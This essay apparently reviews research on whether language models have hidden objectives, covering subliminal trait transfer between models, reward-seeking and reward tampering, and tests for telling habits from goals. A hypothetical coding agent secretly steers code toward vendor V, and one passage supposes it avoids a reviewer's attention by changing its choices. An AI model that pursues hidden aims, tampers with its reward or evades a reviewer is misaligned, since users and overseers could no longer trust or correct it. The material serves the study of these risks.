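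Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict that last finding. They finetuned all the weights of a very small model, and the preference still passed to the student. They also found that teacher and student don't have to share their initial weights, although it helps a great deal. When the same model was teacher and student, 97% of the runs produced a student that named the animal with higher probability than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers. In those runs, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different order of training text, only 19% of the runs produced such a student, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

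Part of the signal is how often the teacher starts a list with each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in their smallest models, but only 5% to 36% remained in another family. Most of these experiments used small models and preferences for animals, so they don't show that more complicated traits pass between large commercial models in the same way.

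Students may pick up a tendency to mention something rather than a preference for it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told some teachers to love cats and others to hate them. When asked to name an animal they loved, students of the first group named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students had mostly acquired a readiness to mention cats. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher was told to love it and only 3% when it was told to hate it.

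A readiness to say "cat" that survives a change from love to hatred is unlikely to be an objective. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this habit, because the data contain only numbers. OpenAI's attempt to filter out creature words might therefore be incomplete. If a model prone to mentioning goblins writes training data for a closely related model, some of that tendency might pass on even after the filter has removed every mention of goblins, though OpenAI reports no test of this.

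### Being shaped by reward and pursuing it

Subliminal learning needs no reward, but the goblins and the long answers did earn higher scores. It is tempting to conclude that the model produced them to get those scores. The basic update rule of reinforcement learning shows why this doesn't follow. In its simplest form, known as REINFORCE, the change in the weights θ after one attempt is

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

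Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to output a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make a more probable. The reward R, multiplied by a small constant η, determines how far they move. R enters the calculation only after the model has produced its output, so the model can learn to do what earns reward without representing reward.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, developed this point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button is what changes its weights. It could now press the button itself, but it has no apparent reason to, because its training has strengthened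 only computations about trash. If it has come to care about clean rooms, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing would train it to press the button and neglect the trash.

Turner argues that a model need not end up wanting reward, even if training keeps whatever earns the most reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their goal in life. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes along with it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, its training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward.

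Turner limits this argument to methods that use reward to adjust the model's behaviour directly, as REINFORCE does. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in an online forum, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Some systems, for instance, predict the reward of each possible action and take the one with the highest prediction. But GRPO and its relatives, which developers commonly use on language models, are the kind of method Turner had in mind.

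For language models, pretraining poses a more serious problem. The robot in the example had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has already learned from text, some of it about reward, graders and AI systems that try to score well. Reasoning such as "the grader will probably like this" can therefore occur from the start of reinforcement learning, which can then make it more frequent. Turner accepted this in a 2025 follow-up and withdrew the argument that reward-seeking thoughts could not arise early enough.

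A small calculation shows what the dispute then depends on. Suppose that a model reasons about the grader in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of G, and the others earn H, so the overall average is pG + (1 − p)H. Reinforcement learning adjusts p through the weights. If we write p as 1/(1 + e^−x), the pressure on x is the slope of the average reward,

p(1 − p)(G − H).

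When p is practically zero, as with the robot, there is almost no pressure toward reasoning about the grader, however much reward it would bring. Pretraining raises p above zero, and the pressure then depends on G − H, the advantage of thinking about the grader over doing what has worked before. If habits already bring just as much reward, the pressure disappears again.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a reason to expect varied training to favor models that work out what the grader will reward. They can use that approach on any task, while a habit learned on one kind of task is little use on a new kind. But the essay notes that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a few narrow tendencies could do equally well. Current models still behave much like their pretrained versions in many respects, which suggests that reinforcement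 learning has not pushed them all the way to the highest-scoring behavior.

If a grader scores programs with library A and library B equally, a model gets no extra reward for reasoning about which library the grader favours. If the grader scores programs with A slightly higher, a model that has worked this out can choose A immediately, whereas a habit takes many rewarded attempts to form.

The evidence on actual models is mixed. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually gave a model more opportunity and encouragement to cheat, until it could rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a drive to raise the reward signal by any available means. But a model might also seek reward by giving graders what they like, and Turner grants that the experiment doesn't test this. The honesty of Højmark and colleagues' late-training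 model depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, which suggests that it was seeking reward.

The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce such a system unprompted, but would concede the point if a trained system made that choice in more than 70% of varied tests and also tried to interfere with the reward signal. A coding agent that imported A purely to please its grader, and always finished the job, could fall well short of that standard and still have a hidden objective.

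## What distinguishes pursuing a goal from behaving regularly?

If a coding agent has imported library A in five hundred programs, the rule "it always imports A" predicts its next choice very well. Saying that the agent imports A to achieve something is useful only if it improves on that prediction in at least some cases. The idea of judging goal-directedness by prediction comes from philosophy, and researchers have since turned it into a formula for calculating when a habit and an objective look different and when they look the same.

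### Goals as a way to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* reasons from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the thing will do what its designers meant it to do, and ignores the physics. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This lets someone who has never seen a chess program's code predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

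Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and that nothing further is needed. Even a thermostat qualifies, and Dennett is happy to say that it turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. But the predictions do have to come true. People also use astrology to predict one another's behaviour, but it doesn't work, so Dennett says there are no "astrological systems".

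Someone taking the intentional stance toward the coding agent might suppose that it wants to bring customers to the vendor that profits from A. If so, the agent should import A, and so far it always has. But the plain rule "it imports A" has predicted this equally well.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Decision theorists describe goals with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Every behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't define a goal-directed system as one whose behaviour does this.

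AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* presents this objection, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had made, with the example of a creature that just twitches. Let h* be the exact sequence of things the creature does, and define

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 otherwise.

The creature maximises U perfectly, but so would a rock, given a suitable U. Shah made this point against an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. The blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right, but that the issue is more complicated than Shah thinks.

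Suppose U is 1 for every program that imports A. The coding agent can then be described as maximising the number of programs that import A. That description sounds like a goal, but it makes exactly the same predictions as the habit.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts all this and proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by modelling it as a maximiser. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and pick the one that maximises U, but it would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot is not goal-directed by this criterion. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed constant.

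By this standard, importing library A five hundred times is a habit, since one line of code predicts every import. The agent's choices could count as pursuing a goal if it worked on forty kinds of project and always picked the library that the project's documentation linked to the same vendor. Listing its habits would then take forty entries, but "it picks the vendor's library" would still describe every choice in one line.

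The essay also allows a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if *you* can best predict it by assuming it has a goal. Shah objected in the comments that this version is too broad for identifying dangerous systems, because many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter complained that the criterion is of little practical help. To check whether a maximiser is the most efficient model of a system, one has to work out what the system does and compare that with what various maximisers would do, and by then one could have answered the original safety question directly.

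### A formula for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal than by assuming that it picks at random.

A goal alone doesn't predict how often an imperfect agent will slip up, so the measure considers every level of competence. For each level of average success, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves that success. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids building in assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of option d in situation s is

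p(d | s) = e^(β·U(d, s)) / Σ e^(β·U(d′, s)),

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the option and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β fits best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log p(d | s) − log(1/n)].

Here n is the number of options, and the average is over the situations the system meets and the decisions it actually makes. For a sequence of decisions, each decision's term is added to the others.

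MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predicted probability of going towards the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. With natural logarithms, the average log probability is

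0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

compared with log ½ ≈ −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

One can read these scores as evidence. Over ten runs, the 80% mouse's choices are typically about e^1.9 ≈ 7 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under coin tossing. For the perfect mouse, the factor is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

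Doubling all the utilities leaves the MEG score unchanged, because β halves. A system always scores zero for a result it can't influence. Less intuitively, a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β may be negative. MEG therefore measures how far the cheese governs the choice, in either direction. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would mark avoidance.

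However, the formula compares the goal only with random choice, which is a weak rival, and not with a habit. A *deterministic* system, one that always does the same thing in the same situation, gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The twitching creature's utility function has the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. They get around the problem by measuring goal-directedness towards results outside the system's own actions. For the coding agent, these would be the effects of the import rather than the import itself.

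### A habit and an objective in two settings

For example, suppose a coding agent does half its jobs for companies whose systems connect library A to vendor V's hosting service, and the other half for companies whose systems connect library B to it. The agent's instructions describe the company's system, and programs with either library pass all the tests. One model habitually imports A, doing so in 95% of its programs in both settings. Another has the objective of using V, and in 95% of its programs it imports whichever library connects to V.

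| Model | Imports A where A leads to V | Imports A where B leads to V | Score for "the program uses A" | Score for "V is used" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 95% | 95% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Vendor objective | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0.49 |

The 0.49 comes from the same sum as the mouse's score: 0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05 − log ½. One of the zeros is the habit's score for the goal "V is used". Under this goal, the model would pick the library that leads to V with the same probability q in both settings. The model with the habit picks that library in 95% of its programs in one setting and 5% in the other, or half overall, so the best-fitting q is ½. That predicts the model's choices no better than a coin toss, which gives a score of zero.

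In the setting where A leads to V, the two models behave identically, so an observer who saw only those programs would calculate 0.49 for both models and both goals. After ten such programs, the hypothesis that the model wants V to be used would typically give the observed imports about 140 times the probability that coin tossing would, even for the model that merely has a habit. More programs of the same kind would raise this figure without making it easier to tell the models apart.

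An uneven mixture of jobs can also mislead. If A leads to V in 90% of the jobs, the model with the habit uses V in 86% of its programs and scores 0.29 for "V is used", even though V doesn't affect its choices. The warning sign is its higher score, 0.49, for "the program uses A".

The score of 0.49 in the bottom row also has more than one possible explanation. A model might have learned from its training text to write down whichever library is mentioned next to V's name. In this example it would score the same as the model with the vendor objective, even though its choices would not depend on whether V gains a customer. To tell the two models apart, a tester would have to mention V next to a library that does not lead to V.

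A zero can mislead in the other direction, by making a goal look like a habit. For example, a model that wants V to be used might import A everywhere because it can't write working programs with B. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that consistent failure to reach a goal may show a lack of ability rather than the lack of the goal, which is one of their reasons for also examining a model's internals. Everitt and colleagues (2025) instead proposed measuring what a model can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best that a model of that ability could achieve.

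### When the specified goal becomes easier to reach

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

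The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and computed the best possible behaviour for each version. They then calculated one score for the specified goal and another for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour, using a small neural network to search for that function.

| Goal squares | Score for the specified goal | Score for the best unstated goal found |
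|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the specified goal falls by about half as the goal gets easier, with a slight rise at the end. It falls because success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when there are more ways to succeed. The score for the unstated goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's route more precisely than the specified goal, which rewards all goal squares equally.

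Open choices have the same structure. Programs using library A and programs using library B would both satisfy the shop owner's request, but the agent keeps choosing the same library. If the two libraries are equally good, the effect is even stronger than in CliffWorld. Both options then have the same utility, so the formula gives each a probability of ½ whatever β is, and the agent's choice of library scores exactly zero for the specified goal. Any goal that favours A will fit the choice much better.

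The agent's behaviour in CliffWorld does not show that it is pursuing that narrower goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed the behaviour from the specified reward, so we know what the agent was optimising. It went to the nearer squares only because every extra step lost it a point, which also means that its choice of square was partly constrained. MEG depends only on what the agent does, so a table listing a move for each square would get the same score, as would a fixed rule of walking to the nearest goal square. Moving the start could help distinguish that rule from the narrower goal, because an agent following the rule might then end up at a different goal square, whereas one pursuing those particular squares would still head for them.

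A good fit between a goal and a system's behavior is also weaker evidence the more goals were tried. The score for an unstated goal is the highest score among all the utility functions considered, so adding candidates can raise it but never lower it. If the candidates include the specified goal, the highest score must be at least as high as the specified goal's. In the first row of the table, the unstated goal scores lower, 34.3 against 37.8, because the network's search isn't guaranteed to find the best function. Someone who tries enough hidden objectives on a coding agent will likewise find one that fits.

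The measure does at least detect randomness. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the specified goal fell from 2.4 to below 0.01, and the score for the best unstated goal fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

### Is the goal in the system or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, partly because of what they call granularity. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal and get a different goal that fits the same behaviour. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now, keep it for later, or only stop being hungry.

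The model with the vendor objective has this problem too. Its choices fit the goal that V is used, but they fit equally well the goal that V earns money or that V overtakes a competitor. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that if a decision affects a later result only through an earlier one, the earlier result scores at least as high on the measure. So if V earns money from these programs only because they use its service, "V is used" will score at least as high as "V earns money", even if the model's goal is for V to earn money. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because evidence of a long-term goal will show up in its short-term effects, where it is easier to look for.

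Their point partly answers the objection. A shop owner who wants to know whether V's interests influence the code doesn't need to know whether the model's goal is to increase V's revenue or its reputation. When the difference does matter, one can look for a case where the two goals would lead to different choices. If V gave its service away to charities, a model with the goal of earning V money would have no reason to use it in a charity's program, while a model with the goal of getting V used still would. But this only separates goals that someone has thought of, and there will always be others.

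Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the result depends on how one chooses to describe the situation. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so pursuing the black hole looks the same as wandering. Whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on whether one treats the two routes as different outcomes or the same one.

MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a system's score may be misleadingly low if it is pursuing a result that nobody thought to measure. Recording a result on a fine scale instead of as yes or no can also change the score. They therefore advise treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. On that reading, the black hole is not much of a problem, because a score of zero means only that these observations give no evidence of a goal. For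 the coding agent, a zero for "V is used" rules out only that the agent was pursuing V in the settings tested.

The objection about other agents is that MEG treats everything around the system as part of an environment that doesn't respond to its intentions. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can smell the cheese and watch each other. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which in turn depends on what the other expects of it. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

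A coding agent may well be in this position. If a second model reviews its programs, an agent with the goal of promoting V might pick B for a while to avoid attention, and its score for "V is used" would be low even though it has that goal. An experimenter can make the calculation straightforward again by giving the reviewer a fixed rule, so that it behaves like any other part of the environment. But the result holds for an agent facing that reviewer, and the agent may act differently with a reviewer that adapts to it.

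Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They add that anyone who follows Dennett has to accept this, because several accounts of a system's goals can be equally good.

Dennett's own position is less sceptical. *True Believers* describes belief as "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although an observer can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction. Similarly, an observer decides which results to ask about, but that decision doesn't affect how well each result predicts the agent's choices. Anyone who asks whether the choices of the two models in the table follow V will get 0 for one and 0.49 for the other.

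So the critique applies to the unqualified claim that a model "has goal G". It doesn't show that habits and objectives are the same thing under two descriptions, since the two models in the table import different libraries for half of their customers. Rajcic and Søgaard might agree. They are willing to accept measures of goal-directedness as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they are appropriate. They prefer to place agents in realistic simulations and study how they behave under varying constraints, without attributing goals to them. To answer the question about V, such a simulation would have to vary which library leads to V, so it would probably be much the same experiment.

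### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

The measures so far start from a candidate goal and check how well it fits. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to infer the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour, without starting from a candidate. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found a problem they called *degeneracy*: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all behaviour optimal, because no action is then better than any other.

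Ng and Russell narrowed the set with rules of thumb. They preferred rewards that made the observed behaviour stand out as clearly as possible from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also added an adjustable penalty that favoured rewards that are zero in all but a few states. These rules are reasonable, but the analyst chooses them and can't infer them from the behaviour. Importing A every time fits a reward for using A, a reward for using V and a reward for using whatever is most popular. A preference for simple rewards would select the first, whether or not it was correct.

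Better data of the same kind doesn't remove the difficulty. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch noted that one can't identify the reward even with perfect information about the best behaviour. But they found that if an agent's choices include some randomness, as in the MEG formula, and it pursues the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, one can identify the reward from its behaviour in both. The table with the two settings uses the same principle, but only to decide between two candidates.

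Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world, knows exactly what its actions lead to in the environment where it was observed, and always does what it expects to be best. Even under these generous assumptions, its choice in a new environment may be impossible to predict.

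Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In its usual environment, three in five patients recover with treatment 1 and two in five with treatment 0. They construct two causal models of how the treatments interact with blood pressure. Both reproduce all the observed frequencies exactly, but they give different predictions for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In the first model, treatment 1 would help four in five of these patients and treatment 0 only one in five, while in the second, treatment 1 would help two in five and treatment 0 four in five. An AI that had learned the first model would therefore prescribe treatment 1 to these patients and an AI that had learned the second would prescribe treatment 0, even though the two would have behaved identically before the second drug was introduced.

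Past behaviour can still help an observer predict the AI's choice. With no data, the advantage that the AI expects from treatment 1 among the new patients, measured as a difference between success rates, could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observations narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. Both treatments remain possible, but in other cases the range lies entirely on one side of zero, and an observer can then rule out a decision. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range further. If the AI learns that some part of its environment has changed but not how, the range returns to its full width, and the observer can't rule out anything.

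The AI might also be pursuing something slightly different from the outcome we record. Suppose that when our test shows a patient is healthy, the AI's own standard agrees at least 90% of the time. The bounds on Δ then widen to −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the AI's standard relates to our test, the bounds become −1 and 1. Bellot and colleagues conclude that we then can't infer anything about the AI's choice in a new environment.

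A hidden objective behind an open choice is close to this worst case, because the test results reveal nothing about it. The two possible outcomes of an experiment are therefore not equally informative. Suppose V moves from A to B and the model knows this. If the model switches to B, it does not simply have a habit of importing A. If it stays with A, it was not pursuing V, but it may be pursuing some other result that A still brings about.

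## Does the choice adapt to new circumstances, or merely repeat?

A coding agent can be consistent across contexts in two ways. If it imports library A for every customer, it repeats the same action, as we'd expect from a habit. If it imports A for some customers and B for others, but every program ends up using vendor V, it reaches the same result through different actions, as we'd expect from an objective. The word "consistent" covers both, which causes confusion because evidence of the first kind of consistency can be evidence against the second, as it was in the example with two settings.

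### Swap, block and cost

Suppose a tester suspects that the agent picks A because A leads to some result R. Let P(R | A) and P(R | B) be the probabilities of R after each choice, w the weight that R carries in the model's choices, and c the extra cost of using A, such as longer code. A model with this objective picks A if

w · [P(R | A) − P(R | B)] > c.

A model with a habit of strength h picks A if h > c. The probabilities don't affect the choice, because the habit doesn't depend on what A leads to.

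In a *swap test*, which those two settings illustrated, the tester changes the bracket by exchanging what the two options lead to. In a *block test*, the tester makes A unavailable. This requires at least three options, because with only two the agent would have to pick B. In a *cost test*, the tester raises c until the agent gives up A.

| Test | What the tester changes | Habit of importing A | Objective of getting V used |
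|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | B now leads to V, and A doesn't | Stays with A | Switches to B |
| Block | A is gone, B is the usual substitute, and the rarer C leads to V | Takes B | Takes C |
| Cost | A needs extra work | Accepts the same amount of work wherever A leads | Accepts extra work only where A leads to V |

The cost test is the easiest to misread. Both conditions above have the form "something is greater than c", so both models give up A once c is large enough, and the point at which an agent switches measures only how strong its preference is. The test becomes informative when combined with a swap. If the agent will write ten extra lines to use A, the tester can move V to B and see whether it still writes ten extra lines for A. Models keep choosing Python for projects it suits badly, which shows that a preference can persist despite a disadvantage, but not what the preference is for.

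All of this assumes that the agent knows what has changed and can act on it. For a language model, either assumption may be false.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues ran experiments that amount to several of these tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They drew mazes in text, with one symbol per square, and told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It could see the whole maze and chose one move at a time. The model attempted each of 300 mazes ten times. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to densely walled.

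The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed each maze, and swapped its start and goal. These changes keep the difficulty the same but alter which moves lead to the goal, so they work as swap tests for the specified goal. Across 300 pairs of mazes, neither the success rate nor the share of moves on a shortest route changed significantly.

That null result is weaker than it sounds. If the starts and goals were scattered at random, a model with a bias towards moving right would lose on some rotated mazes what it gained on others, and a test for an overall shift could miss the bias. The accuracy of the moves is better evidence. In the open mazes, every move the model made was on a shortest route, wherever the goal lay, and no fixed sequence of moves could achieve that. (In the densest mazes, the figure was 66.6%.)

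A second set of mazes contained a key, and in some of them a locked door blocked the direct route to the goal. In those mazes, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17.0% of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9% of them and made few moves off a shortest route, but 75.0% of those moves went towards the key. In a third type of maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, so the choice between them was open in the strict sense. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

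Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the task. The model may instead have been distracted, in which case any unusual letter on the map would have drawn it off course. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained keys and doors even for mazes without a door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that followed this advice carelessly would collect keys it didn't need. Finally, getting the key could be a separate objective alongside reaching the goal.

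The numbers aren't enough to settle the question, partly because there is no baseline to compare them with. Whether 75% is a lot depends on the layout of the maze. If the only wrong turn leads to the key, every wrong move goes towards the key, whatever caused it.

The 67.3% has a similar problem. It is well above what a coin toss would produce over a hundred independent runs, but a model might prefer one of two equally short routes for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a tendency to try "up" first. Arghal and colleagues ran the same mazes without the key and report how often the model succeeded and how accurate its moves were. They don't report how often it took the route where the key would have been, which is the figure needed to tell whether the key affected the choice.

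They report that paired runs with and without the key shared 65.6% of their squares on average, and treat this low overlap as a sign of the key's influence. But the model's choices are partly random, so two runs of the *same* maze would also differ. Suppose the key had no effect and the model took that route 67.3% of the time with or without it. Two independent runs would then take the same route in 0.673² + 0.327² ≈ 56% of pairs. If the key had instead raised the share from 50% to 67.3%, they would do so in 50% of pairs, so the overlap can hardly distinguish the two cases. The control does show that the key did little harm, since the success rate was 71.4% with it and 75.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

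The two mazes with useless keys give a rough measure of how strongly the key attracted the model. The model took the key in about two thirds of runs when doing so required no extra steps, and in about a sixth when it presumably required a detour. So the attraction was weak compared with the specified goal, but either a weak habit or a weak objective would produce this result. To tell them apart, researchers could keep the layout but change what the objects do, for instance by having the prompt explain that a stone opens doors and a key does nothing. A model that collected keys for the access they give should then go for the stone. If it kept collecting keys, the word itself would be the more likely attraction. If it went for any odd symbol, distraction would be the more likely explanation.

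### What the model's activations revealed

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read information about the maze from them. Given the coordinates of a square, the best probe correctly identified its contents (the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing) about 70% of the time. It identified the goal square in at least 83% of cases, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too and was poor at detecting walls, so the activations evidently contained an approximate map of the maze.

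Such a map could explain some apparent lapses, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right in the maze as the model represents it. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some randomly chosen wrong moves would also be right on a slightly wrong map, and the study doesn't report how many. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better (about 87%) than the decoded one (82.5%), which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the maze.

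The activations also held traces of a plan. Before the model began to reason, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, probes could decode the next move much more accurately (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but the map less accurately. The reasoning seems to have narrowed the model's focus from the whole maze to the next step.

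Information can be readable from a network without the network using it. To check whether the model used it, the researchers replaced activations with those from a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing them at all layers at once always did. The model's choice therefore depends on this information, but not on any single layer they tested.

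All of this supports the view that the model was pursuing the specified goal. None of it bears on the key, because the probes had no category for keys. Adding one might not help much, since a model distracted by the key and a model pursuing it would both have to represent its location.

### Unable or unwilling?

A blurred map limits what a model can achieve, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allowed for such limits with the score

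GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R_actual is the model's average performance, R_random is what random choices would achieve, and R_able is what the model would achieve if it fully used the abilities it has. Suppose that random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. The model scores 0.5. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1.

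The researchers estimated R_able by breaking tasks into parts. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with a random error of about 10%. It could measure each block as often as it liked and average the results. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors from that test to simulate which blocks it would pick if it measured just as carefully when building a tower.

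Most of the eight models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, performed below their ability. All eight took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to make a real effort helped somewhat, but did not bring its performance up to its ability.

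In another task, the models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well as when building was the whole task. GPT-4o did no better than the others at the combined task, and it scored lower because it was almost flawless at building alone. Performance on the combined task alone would not have revealed this difference.

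The method depends on the models trying hard at the parts. If they make too little effort there too, R_able is too low and the score too high. Difficulty in combining the steps can also look like a lack of effort, although Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach.

Before a swap test, a tester should therefore check whether the agent can write working programs with B when told to use it. Before a block test, the tester should check the same for C.

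The score can't show whether a model has a hidden objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and that a model might fall short because training has also given it other aims, such as finishing quickly. But a model with no other aim could also score low. Persistence isn't always a sign of purpose either. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and measured the same block again and again simply because they had just done so. The number of measurements per block is therefore not a reliable measure of motivation, even though psychologists sometimes measure motivation in a similar way, by how long people continue when each further step brings them less.

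### Do preferences survive rewording?

Many researchers study what models prefer by making them choose between pairs of options. At a minimum, the answer should not depend on how the options are presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats a choice that flips when the options trade places, or when their labels change from a and b to x and y, as a response to surface form. Passing this check is a good sign, but it shows only the first kind of consistency, because a habit would also survive rewording.

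In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of rewording a question and changing the task. They had five models choose between countries, for example on which has better "vibes" or is more democratic, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In Llama-3.3-70B, rewording the question shifted the choices significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of comparisons would come out positive by chance. Changing the task shifted the choices in 22 of 60 (37%).

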